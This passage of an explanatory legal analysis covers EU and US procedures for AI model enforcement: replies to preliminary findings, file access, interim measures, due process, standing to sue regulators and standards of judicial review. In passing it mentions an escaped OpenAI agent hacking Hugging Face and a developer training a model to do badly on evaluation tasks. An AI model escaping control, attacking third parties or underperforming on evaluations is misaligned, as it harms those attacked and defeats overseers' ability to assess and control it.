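The provider gets at least 21 days to reply. The draft had allowed 14, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, in line with EU competition law. The reply may not exceed 50 pages. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to have the power to waive this limit, but the final text includes no such power.

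The procedure does not include an oral hearing either. BSA pointed out that in competition cases, companies can ask for one and an independent hearing officer oversees the procedure. Such an officer would be especially useful for disputes about deadlines and documents, which the Commission now settles itself even though it is also the accuser.

A company under investigation has a right of access to the file, which lets it see the evidence the regulator holds. Under the European Commission's regulation, the company receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can normally read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not be employees of the company or tell it what they have read. If one of them joins the company or a competitor within three years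 of the investigation, the Commission must be told and assured that the person no longer has the documents. The Commission may provide redacted copies instead to avoid a disproportionate delay.

CCIA Europe wanted to restrict this access to people who need to know. Developers need the file to defend themselves, but a file on one developer can contain the secrets of several others.

Even the outside experts cannot see certain documents, including the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the national authorities, the AI Board (which represents the member states) and the scientific panel. The Commission may still disclose and use these documents when necessary to prove an infringement. The regulation has no matching exception for documents that would help the company.

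### A disputed evaluation, day by day

Suppose the Commission sends a provider preliminary findings on 1 March 2027, accusing it of negligently failing to reduce a systemic risk. The main evidence is an evaluation like the one with the simulated power grid. The model completed 12 of 40 tasks with its filters off, but only two in the provider's own tests, which kept the filters on.

The 21 days start on the next working day, so the reply may be due on Monday 22 March. The provider asks for the file at once and names two lawyers and three technical experts. The regulation gives the Commission no deadline for setting the terms of disclosure. If that takes a week, the experts start reading the file on 8 March and have until 15 March to request versions that they can show their client. The 21 days keep running in the meantime. Before the deadline passes, the provider can ask for more time, but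 the Commission may refuse if an extension would harm the investigation.

The provider's engineers receive the evaluation report because the findings mention it. The 40 tasks may be blacked out, since a testing firm owns them and a developer that saw them could train its next model to do badly on them. The outside experts can read the tasks but know the model much less well than the engineers do. The provider may also have no logs of its own if the Commission made it switch off logging.

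The experts should first check how often the evaluators ran each task. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of such attacks and the evaluators ran each one once, a score of 12 is compatible with a true success rate between about 18% and 45%. To repeat the test, the experts need the model without its filters, running in an environment that the provider's staff can't observe. Setting up that environment could easily take a week. The provider can run its own set of similar tasks more quickly, but the Commission may answer that those tasks were easier to block.

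The provider would probably gain little by arguing that officials had no right to switch off the filters. Access must be free of constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and Uuk makes a good case for testing models both with and without safeguards, since each test measures something different. The provider would do better to argue that the findings treat what the model could do as a measure of the risk to the public. The Commission would reply that attackers can get around filters, so the provider would need evidence of how often they succeed.

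A member of the scientific panel may already have warned colleagues in a memo that the test without filters overstated the risk, which is the same argument the provider is making. That memo would probably help the defence more than anything else in the file, but the provider has no right to see it. Its best hope is to ask a court later to order the memo's release.

The page limit matters less than the deadline. Fifty pages at the permitted maximum of 4,700 characters each hold nearly 40,000 words, and test results can go into annexes, which don't count toward the limit if they serve only as evidence. The limit would be a problem if the findings covered five or six separate breaches, each with its own technical dispute.

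The Commission might respond by rerunning the evaluation with the filters on. If it then relied on the new result without showing it to the provider, its decision would have the same defect as the one against UPS.

If the reply convinces the Commission, the Commission closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, for example because the risks have changed significantly or the provider misled it. If the reply does not convince it, it has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation, even an invitation to a dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. CCIA Europe asked unsuccessfully for these steps to pause the period instead of restarting it. A provider may have to defend a model ten years later, so it should keep the model, its filters and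 its test records even after it stops selling the model.

### Measures before a hearing

These rules on findings, replies and the file apply only to fines. When the Commission wants a provider to withdraw a model, the provider must rely on a more general right. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the clause of the AI Act that gives model providers the same procedural rights as companies that sell other products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait for a response, the authority may act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

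A provider therefore has fewer guaranteed rights when it could lose a product than when it could be fined. It might argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires more, since the Charter gives everyone the right to be heard before a measure that affects them individually and adversely is taken, and the right to see their own file.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach. Suppose that two days before a model's planned release, officials receive documents suggesting that the provider skipped the required risk assessment for biological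 weapons. The Commission could block the release. It could not do so because of danger alone if the provider appeared to have met all its duties.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not models, and that an implementing regulation can't add to the act it implements. The argument is serious, because the Act requires the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, and arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for fines, and a power to ban a model is hard to describe as either. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. It could also cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases, although no legislation provided for them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late.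 The outcome is hard to predict, but any provider that the Commission kept off the market would have a strong reason to challenge the power in court.

CCIA Europe's other complaint, that the power comes without a right to be heard, is weaker because Article 94 of the Act provides that right whether or not the regulation repeats it. But the urgency that justifies an interim measure will often justify skipping the hearing too, so many providers could respond only after the ban took effect. The regulation sets no maximum length for the ban, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

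Uuk supported the power but called its restriction to the period before proceedings arbitrary, and it does seem so. Read literally, the restriction means the Commission would lose the power to order interim measures against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents on the day it opened proceedings about them, and would then have to use Article 93. The final text kept the restriction.

### The American test

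The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and this protects companies too. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to work out what process is due. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading medical reports and letting him reply in writing. He argued that they owed him an oral hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

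- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because his benefits did not depend on financial need, officials could assess doctors' reports on paper, and he could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

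A developer ordered to withdraw a model would have a better case than Eldridge on the first two factors. It could lose most of the model's commercial life, and it usually can't recover lost sales from the federal government. The risk of error is also high, because evaluation results depend so much on testing conditions. Given even three days to read the evaluation and reply, the developer might show that officials had overlooked a filter. The government's interest would then decide the case. That interest is very strong if an attack may happen tomorrow, but weak if the model has been on sale for six months and officials spent two of them preparing the order.

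In emergencies, the Supreme Court has long let officials act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it allowed the city to seize and destroy spoiled poultry, since the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal power to stop mining immediately when a mine posed an imminent danger.

But the hearing afterwards must come quickly. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted the immediate suspension but found that the state had violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank official's suspension, partly because a grand jury had already found grounds to charge him with a crime.

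The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test on timing, because a developer that applied for a hearing immediately would have a decision within 30 days. The developer could still argue that *Mallen* involved an independent check by a grand jury, whereas the Secretary of Commerce could act on the department's own evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because it provides no hearing, although the government would point out that a company can go straight to an appeals court. Federal judges have already ruled on due process for an AI company in Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon.

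### Reassessing a designation

A systemic-risk designation can become outdated, and Article 52 of the AI Act lets the provider ask for reassessment after six months. The Commission bases designations on criteria such as a model's size, its test results and its number of users. Suppose it designates a model on 1 February 2027, mainly because thousands of European businesses use it, and by summer most of them have switched to newer models. From 1 August, the provider can request reassessment and submit the new user figures.

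According to the European Commission's text, the Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation on 1 November, the provider can't ask again until 1 May 2028.

Article 52 allows later reassessment only for models the Commission has designated at its own discretion. A provider cannot request it if its model is in the class because of the computing power used in training and the Commission has refused to make an exception. There is some logic to this, because the computing power used to train a model never decreases. But a model that was exceptional in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, and its provider would still bear the costs of the stricter class.

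EU courts won't hear a provider's challenge to a refusal to lift its designation if the refusal merely confirms an earlier decision. Otherwise, companies could restart the two-month deadline for suing whenever they liked by sending another letter. A refusal based on a fresh examination of important new facts counts as a new decision. The rule that a request must contain new reasons therefore limits what providers can ask for, but also makes refusals easier to challenge.

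## Who may sue

A court will review a regulator's decision only if the person suing has **standing**, meaning a close enough connection to the decision. A developer ordered to withdraw a model nearly always has it. Someone who fears the model and thinks the regulator too lax often doesn't, and the court then dismisses the case without considering whether the decision was lawful.

### Three requirements in the United States

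The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". As the Supreme Court explained in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), this means that a person who sues must show:

- an injury, meaning a real harm that she has suffered or will probably suffer personally
- causation, meaning that the conduct she is suing over probably caused the harm or will cause it
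- redressability, meaning that a judgment in her favour would probably repair or prevent the harm

A developer ordered to withdraw a model easily meets all three requirements. It loses sales, the order causes the loss, and annulling the order would let it sell the model again. Firms that built products on the model can usually sue too, because their losses follow predictably from the order. The Court has said that customers, suppliers and competitors may have standing even when the regulation applies to someone else.

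Competitors are the businesses most likely to complain that a regulator is too lenient. A developer that paid for expensive safeguards may lose customers to a rival that the regulator allowed to skip them. The developer would also have to show that its interest is arguably one the safety law protects. Courts apply this test generously, though the government could argue that Congress meant to protect the public from dangerous models rather than to shield careful companies from cheaper rivals.

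Members of the public find it much harder to sue, as the 2024 case shows. The Food and Drug Administration had relaxed its conditions for prescribing the abortion drug mifepristone. Doctors who opposed abortion sued, arguing among other things that they would have to spend time treating women with complications. The Court unanimously found this too speculative. It added that a doctor can't challenge a higher speed limit on the ground that it may bring more crash victims to the emergency room. An emergency doctor who expects casualties from an AI-assisted attack would presumably fail for the same reason.

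The medical associations in the case had spent money on studies and petitions, but the Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". A think tank therefore can't sue a regulator merely because it paid for its own evaluation of a model. The Court also rejected the argument that the associations should have standing because perhaps nobody else could sue, since the Constitution leaves some disputes to elected politicians.

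A federal court in Hawaii has applied these rules to a lawsuit based on fear of AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that even the company's chief executive had acknowledged existential risks from AI. Midpage's case summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), reports that Hunt claimed a personal stake because of expertise in AI safety, and that the court rejected this argument. The court allowed Hunt to amend most of the complaint, and Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt did so in October 2025. A suit against a regulator instead of a company would face the same constitutional test but involve a longer chain of causation, since Hunt would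 also have to link the danger to something the regulator did.

### How courts treat a risk of future harm

Most people who worry about frontier models have not been hurt by one, so they have to argue that a higher risk is itself an injury. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases about regulators, accepted such an argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The agency had allowed new production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The industry estimated that this would give each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000, while the agency estimated 1 in 129,000. The Council had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop the cancer.

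The same judges had earlier dismissed the case because the annual risk looked trivial. They changed their minds when the agency's own expert explained that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. The Council still lost, because the international decisions it relied on were not binding law in the United States.

A year later the D.C. Circuit became more cautious in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), in which a consumer group argued that a federal rule on tyre-pressure warnings in cars was too weak. Judge Kavanaugh held that to sue over a risk, plaintiffs must show that both the increase in risk and the resulting total risk are "substantial". He warned that almost any regulation leaves people slightly less safe than some alternative would, so a looser test would let virtually anyone sue over virtually anything. But he did not rule out a suit merely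 because millions of drivers shared the risk, since each crash injures particular people.

The group then submitted statistics that put the added risk of death at between 0.21 and 1.2 per million each year, or between 1.2 and 8.3 per 100,000 over a lifetime. Even the lowest lifetime figure was higher than the cancer risk in the methyl bromide case. In its second *Public Citizen* judgment (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected the figures because they were unreliable, not because they were too small. The statistician had counted recalled tyres, which often fail for other reasons. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred rule would give an earlier warning, but not the 39% in which it would give a later one. The judges added that the full court might one day have to reconsider how far, if at all, consumers can rely on increased risk to sue.

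The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they often spoke to people the government might want to monitor. The Court held, five to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The injury the plaintiffs feared was too uncertain, because it would occur only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law rather than another, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contacts, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations in the process.

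Some plaintiffs had paid for precautions, such as travelling to meet people in person, but the Court treated these costs as self-inflicted. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not sue a regulator over the cost of defending itself against a newly released model unless an attack was already likely enough to count as an injury. The Court conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. It has since treated this as an alternative to "certainly impending" harm, but has never defined either as a numerical probability.

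### A small chance of a catastrophe

Suppose an association with 500,000 members sues a US regulator for refusing to restrict a model. The association's experts estimate that the refusal adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill one million of the country's 340 million people, and that everyone is equally likely to die in it.

Each member's added risk of death is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 340, or 1 in 3.4 million a year. That is near the bottom of the range Public Citizen claimed. If the danger lasts 20 years, the risk adds up to about 1 in 170,000, between the two estimates in the methyl bromide case. On average, about three members would die, and the court in that case accepted two to four nonfatal cancers.

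Both risks harm an average of three members, but the chance that anyone is harmed is very different. If members develop cancer independently of each other, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The chance of an AI attack in those 20 years is only about 0.2%, but an attack would kill about 1,500 members. A judge who looks at average harm would treat the cases alike, while one who asks whether any member will probably be injured would dismiss the AI case.

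Some legal scholars favour assessing injury by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. *Standing's Expected Value* argues that losing a small chance of a large gain is equivalent to a loss that would certainly count as an injury. Sand, in *Standing Uncertainty*, proposes a similar calculation for people who act on a fear of future harm. The approach makes sense for catastrophes, which nobody can sue to prevent once they have happened. But it would let anyone sue over a very unlikely harm if the possible death toll were large enough, and *Clapper* gives it little support.

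Even a judge who accepted the calculation would have to choose the period over which to measure the risk. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* points out that the Constitution sets no minimum probability and that the odds depend heavily on how one describes the injury. If the model in the example is in use for only two years, each member's risk falls to 1 in 1.7 million, about a thirteenth of the agency's figure for methyl bromide.

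The association's biggest problem would be proving the 1 in 10,000 figure. In the methyl bromide case, both sides relied on a quantitative model that the agency's expert had built. No comparable model exists for AI attacks, and Public Citizen lost even though it had years of data on tyre failures. The association would also need to show that attackers would choose this AI model, get around its filters and succeed. The regulator could reply that restricting this AI model would not prevent the harm, because attackers would use another of similar ability.

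The association would therefore very probably lose. A power company that criminals had already attacked with the model would have a better chance, because it could show a real injury and perhaps that the criminals were likely to return. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agent hacked in the summer of 2026, has suffered an injury, but to get an order about future conduct it would have to show that something similar was likely to happen to it again.

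### Individual concern in the European Union

Under the EU treaties, the addressee of a Commission decision may challenge it. A provider that receives an order about its model therefore has standing automatically. Anyone else must usually show the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means the decision itself changes their legal position and leaves no real choice to whoever carries it out.

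Individual concern is harder to show. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German fruit importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that a decision addressed to someone else must affect the applicant because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, just as the addressee is set apart. The importer's challenge failed because anyone could start importing clementines at any time.

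The test can exclude people with large and certain losses. If the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, a firm that sells hospital software built on it may lose its whole business. But anyone can build software on a model, so the firm's position resembles Plaumann's. It might succeed if it belonged to a fixed group whose position the Commission had to consider, such as firms with contracts signed before the order. Otherwise, if the provider sues, the firm could ask to join the case in support.

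Citizens can almost never meet the test when a danger threatens everyone. In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak and that droughts, heat and floods were already harming them. The Court of Justice accepted that climate change may affect each person differently but held that this did not give them individual concern. A citizen who challenged a Commission decision to close a case against an AI provider would almost certainly fail for the same reason. US courts would at least let her try to prove that her own risk from a shared danger was large enough for her to sue.

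Associations can generally sue only if their members could, if the decision affects the association's own position, or if a law gives them a role in the procedure. In *Greenpeace v Commission* (1998), neither Greenpeace nor local residents could challenge EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands.

In *Unión de Pequeños Agricultores v Council* (2002), Advocate General Jacobs, one of the Court's independent legal advisers, pointed out that the more people a measure affects, the harder it is to challenge under *Plaumann*. He proposed letting people sue if the measure had a substantial adverse effect on their interests. The Court refused, saying that only the member states could change the system. The member states later relaxed the rule for general, non-legislative measures, but a decision about one provider's model is probably not general enough to qualify.

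The Court defends its strict rules on who may sue partly by noting that national courts can ask it whether an EU measure is valid. This route works when a national authority applies the measure to someone, who can then challenge the authority's decision in a national court. The AI Office deals with model providers directly, so a worried citizen will rarely have a national decision to challenge.

### Rights to complain

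EU laws can give people procedural rights that the EU treaties do not. The AI Act gives the public fewer of these rights than either the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's privacy law, or the rules that implement the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions.

| Rule | Who may use it | What the authority must do | Next step in court |
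|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85, on AI systems | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Take the complaint into account | The Act creates none |
| AI Act, Article 89(2), on models | Downstream providers | Hear the complainant before closing proceedings that followed its complaint | The Act creates none |
| GDPR, Articles 77 and 78 | People whose personal data the complaint concerns | Handle the complaint and report on it within three months | A national court |
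| Aarhus rules, on EU bodies | Environmental groups, and some members of the public | Review its own act and answer with reasons | The Court of Justice |

Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require an authority to tell the complainant what it decided. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) concludes that the Act gives individuals no mechanism for redress. The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The paper describes this right too broadly, as covering every algorithmic decision. The person must ask the organisation that used the system, not the regulator. A rejected job applicant could learn what part a hiring program played, but the right would not help someone who fears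 a cyberattack.

Downstream providers are in a better position. Suppose a firm that builds a medical chatbot complains that the underlying model's provider withheld documentation the firm needed. If the European Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to drop them, its implementing regulation entitles the firm to give its views first. The firm has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings. Unlike the provider it accuses, the firm also gets no access to the file, so it may have to comment without knowing why the Commission finds the evidence weak.

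The firm might still be able to challenge the closure in court. In *Metro v Commission* (1977), a wholesaler complained about a manufacturer's restrictive distribution system, and the Commission approved most of it. The Court of Justice let the wholesaler sue because competition law had entitled it to complain. Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a similar right to complain. Ordinary citizens cannot make a comparable argument because they have no formal right to complain about a model.

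The GDPR, by contrast, lets complainants sue the regulator. If a chatbot falsely tells users that a man is a murderer, he can complain to a data protection authority and sue it if it rejects or ignores his complaint. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency had kept records of people's discharge from insolvency for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. The authority in Hesse rejected two complaints about this and argued that a court could check little more than whether it had dealt with them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice disagreed and required full judicial review of such decisions, including their substance.

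However, in another case from Hesse in 2024, the Court of Justice held that an authority need not fine a company or use any other corrective power when the breach does not require it. So the man in the example can insist on a properly reasoned answer, but not on a particular penalty.

The Aarhus rules get around *Plaumann* by giving environmental groups a decision of their own to challenge. A group that has existed for more than two years can ask an EU body to review an act that may breach environmental law. It has eight weeks to ask, and the body must normally answer within 16 weeks after that deadline. Because the answer is addressed to the group, the group can challenge it in the Court of Justice without showing individual concern. Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to use the procedure, for instance with the support of 4,000 people from at least five member states.

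An environmental group could perhaps use this route for the AI Act's rules on documenting a model's energy consumption. It could even argue that a decision about dangerous models falls under environmental law, since the EU treaties include protecting human health among the aims of environmental policy. That argument would probably stretch the term too far if the model's main danger is helping people break into power grids.

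### When a regulator does nothing

Someone who has standing may still lose because the regulator was free to do nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and although the prisoners' lives were at stake, the Supreme Court held that courts normally can't review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide how to spend limited staff and money, and that a refusal to act does not use the state's power to coerce anyone.

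The presumption has exceptions. Congress can write rules that limit the agency's choice, and a court may be able to step in if an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act or has in effect abandoned its duties. The presumption would cover a regulator that declined to restrict one model after reading the evaluations, but it might not cover a regulator that announced it would never restrict any model.

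Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on challenging agencies, lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific steps that the law requires. If a law said that the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend a dangerous model, a court could not compel a suspension. If it said that the Secretary "shall decide within 30 days" after an evaluator reports an imminent risk, a court could order the Secretary to decide, but not what to decide.

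People can also petition an agency to make a general rule, such as one requiring developers to test models with their filters off. Courts can review a refusal, but only lightly. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had given inadequate reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Massachusetts had standing because rising seas threatened its coastline, and the Court gave it "special solicitude" as a state. A state government may therefore be the best plaintiff against a lax AI regulator, although in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Court refused to let states challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants.

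Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows lawsuits over an EU institution's failure to act. A person must first call on the institution to act. If she does so on 1 March and the institution, say the Commission, has not stated its position by 1 May, she has until roughly 1 July to sue. If the Commission replies that it will not act, it has stated a position, so she can no longer sue over a failure to act and must challenge the refusal instead.

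A citizen can challenge a failure to adopt an act only if the act would have been addressed to her or concerned her directly and individually. A restriction on somebody else's model would not meet either condition. A downstream provider has a better chance, because the Court of Justice held in *Guérin Automobiles v Commission* (1997) that people who complain under competition law are entitled to a definite answer they can challenge. The Commission does not have to investigate every such complaint, but it must give reasons for rejecting one.

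### Arguments over wider public standing

The main argument for letting more people sue is that an unlawful failure to protect the public may otherwise never reach a court. In *Re-Thinking Standing Doctrine for the Common Good*, Sohn notes that standing rules have defeated public-interest lawsuits from both the American left and right, and argues that these decisions rest on weak foundations.

There is also a historical argument against the modern three-part test for standing. According to *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing*, federal courts for more than 150 years accepted the cases that Congress had validly assigned to them, and the modern test has produced confusion. Defenders of the test can answer that it at least keeps judges out of purely political disputes. *Smoke and Mirrors* questions whether it does so reliably, because courts demand very different amounts of evidence of future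 injury and so hear some ideologically motivated plaintiffs while turning away people at real risk.

The best argument against wider standing is that politicians, whom voters can remove, should weigh a model's dangers against its benefits, rather than federal judges. Wider standing would also let a group that thinks AI regulation causes deaths by delaying new medicines challenge every restriction, even one that the developer had accepted. A company could quietly fund a group to sue over a rival's model.

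If every EU resident who fears AI had a right to a reasoned answer, complaints could overwhelm the AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 people. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities must hear complaints even though many have too few staff, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission can choose the cases it thinks most important. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) recounts that campaigners filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on the day the law became enforceable.

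A right limited to established associations, as under the Aarhus rules, would avoid most of this. The EU could adopt it by ordinary legislation. The AI Office would have to answer perhaps a few dozen well-prepared requests a year. Judges would review the Office's reasons and would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to decide who may sue. The associations would also need information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that civil society organisations lack the data to audit even high-risk AI systems independently.

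The US Congress has less freedom, because the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that a statute can't give standing to people who have suffered no injury. But Congress can create a right to information, and being denied that information can be an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the election commission had dismissed voters' complaint that a lobbying group had not disclosed its finances as election law required. The Supreme Court let the voters sue because the statute entitled them to the information and expressly allowed challenges to such dismissals. That express permission also overcame the presumption from *Heckler*. An AI law could require developers to publish their evaluation results and let people sue when the regulator dismisses a complaint about missing results. Those suits could force the regulator to pursue the missing results, but not to restrict the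 model if the results were alarming.

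## How closely the court looks

Once a court agrees to hear a challenge, the outcome depends largely on the **standard of review**, the rule for how closely the court examines a regulator's decision. Standards range from judges deciding the case again for themselves to judges upholding any decision that a rational official could have made. In between, judges give varying degrees of **deference**, or weight, to a regulator's judgment because of its expertise or legal role.

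### Law, facts and acceptable risk

Suppose a law lets a regulator withdraw a model that poses a "catastrophic risk". Officials have to decide what the phrase means, for instance whether an attack that kills 60 people is a catastrophe, and establish facts, such as how much the model would help an attacker. They also have to decide how much risk the public should accept. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year may be tolerable for a model that speeds up cancer research but not for one that writes advertisements.

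Judges decide for themselves what a law means. On the facts, they mostly check whether the regulator had reasonable evidence. They are most reluctant to interfere with the regulator's decision about how much risk is acceptable, because no evidence can prove it right or wrong and because officials answer to elected politicians for it.

Judges defer least on questions of law, so lawyers often argue about whether a dispute is over law or evidence. A company that objects to a finding will say that the regulator misread the law, while the regulator will call the same disagreement a matter of evidence. Both descriptions can be fair. For example, whether a 1 in 1,000 chance amounts to a "catastrophic risk" depends both on what the words mean and on how much danger people should put up with.

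### Merits appeals and fines

In a merits appeal, the tribunal answers all three questions itself. If its rules allow, it can consider tests that the regulator never saw. The company still has to persuade the tribunal that the regulator was wrong, but not that it was unreasonable.

The EU courts come close to this when they use their **unlimited jurisdiction**, the power to change the amount of a fine. The recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions this power only for penalties, so an order to withdraw a model gets a narrower review than a fine, even if the order costs the provider more.

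The AI Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, or 15% of turnover, although the fine must also be proportionate. If a provider's turnover doubled from €20 billion to €40 billion last year, its maximum fine rose from €600 million to €1.2 billion on 1 January.

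Suppose the Commission fines the larger provider €800 million for negligently leaving a systemic risk unaddressed for nine months, and the provider persuades the court that the breach lasted only three. The court can then reduce the fine itself, perhaps to €500 million, without sending the case back to the Commission. It could also raise the fine up to €1.2 billion if it found the breach more serious than the Commission had thought.

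The EU courts very rarely increase a fine. In *BASF v Commission* (2007), the General Court, which hears companies' cases before any appeal to the Court of Justice, raised a cartel fine by €54,000 to about €35 million. Reductions can be much larger. In 2022, the same court cut Google's fine over its Android phone system from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. A provider therefore risks little by contesting the amount.

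### Evidence and reasons in American courts

US courts apply the **substantial evidence** test to facts that an agency found in a formal hearing. In *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938), the Supreme Court defined substantial evidence as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), it added that judges must look at the evidence against the agency's finding. They don't decide which side is more convincing. If one expert testifies that a model helps attackers and an equally qualified expert denies it, the regulator may normally believe either.

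**Arbitrary-and-capricious review** also covers the agency's reasoning. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, the federal car safety agency ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or seat belts that close automatically. It expected this to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But it was clear by 1981 that manufacturers would fit nearly all cars with automatic belts, which drivers could easily detach. Under a new president, the agency cancelled the requirement, saying it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit.

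An insurance company sued, and the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not even discussed this. A majority also thought that it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a driver has to act to detach an automatic belt, whereas inertia works against an ordinary one. The Court listed four grounds on which a decision is arbitrary:

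- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence.
- Its decision is too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

The court must judge the agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so the government's lawyers can't replace a bad explanation with a better one later. *State Farm* also shows that a regulator can lose under the test when it weakens safety rules, if somebody has standing to sue.

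An agency must also explain changes of policy. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) point out in *Summer 2026 Update* that the Supreme Court first put this rule into a two-step test in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). A court asks whether the agency changed its policy and, if so, whether it explained the change adequately. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had told them to expect one standard of evidence and then applied another. They lost that argument at the first step, although the FDA's guidance had not been consistent. An AI regulator that tested last year's models with their filters on and this year's with them off would be wise to explain why.

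The substantial evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious tests differ little for factual findings, though lawyers often treat substantial evidence as the stricter one. The D.C. Circuit held in 1984 that both require the same amount of evidence. The main difference is that under the substantial evidence test, the evidence has to come from the hearing.

### Manifest error and irrationality

The EU courts examine complex technical judgments for a **manifest error of assessment**, meaning a clear error of fact or reasoning. Two court rulings have made this test fairly demanding, although its name suggests a looser check than the American one.

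In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and asked for an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European company made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts and refused. The Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid because the experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the reasons were inadequate. The Court held that procedural guarantees, including the duty to examine every relevant aspect carefully and impartially, matter all the more when the Commission has technical discretion. By this standard, a provider could challenge an evaluation by officials who had never worked on biological risks, even if no judge could tell whether the officials were wrong.

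*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a prediction about a merger. Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it expected Tetra to use its strength in cartons to win customers for the machines. The General Court annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced its economic views with their own.

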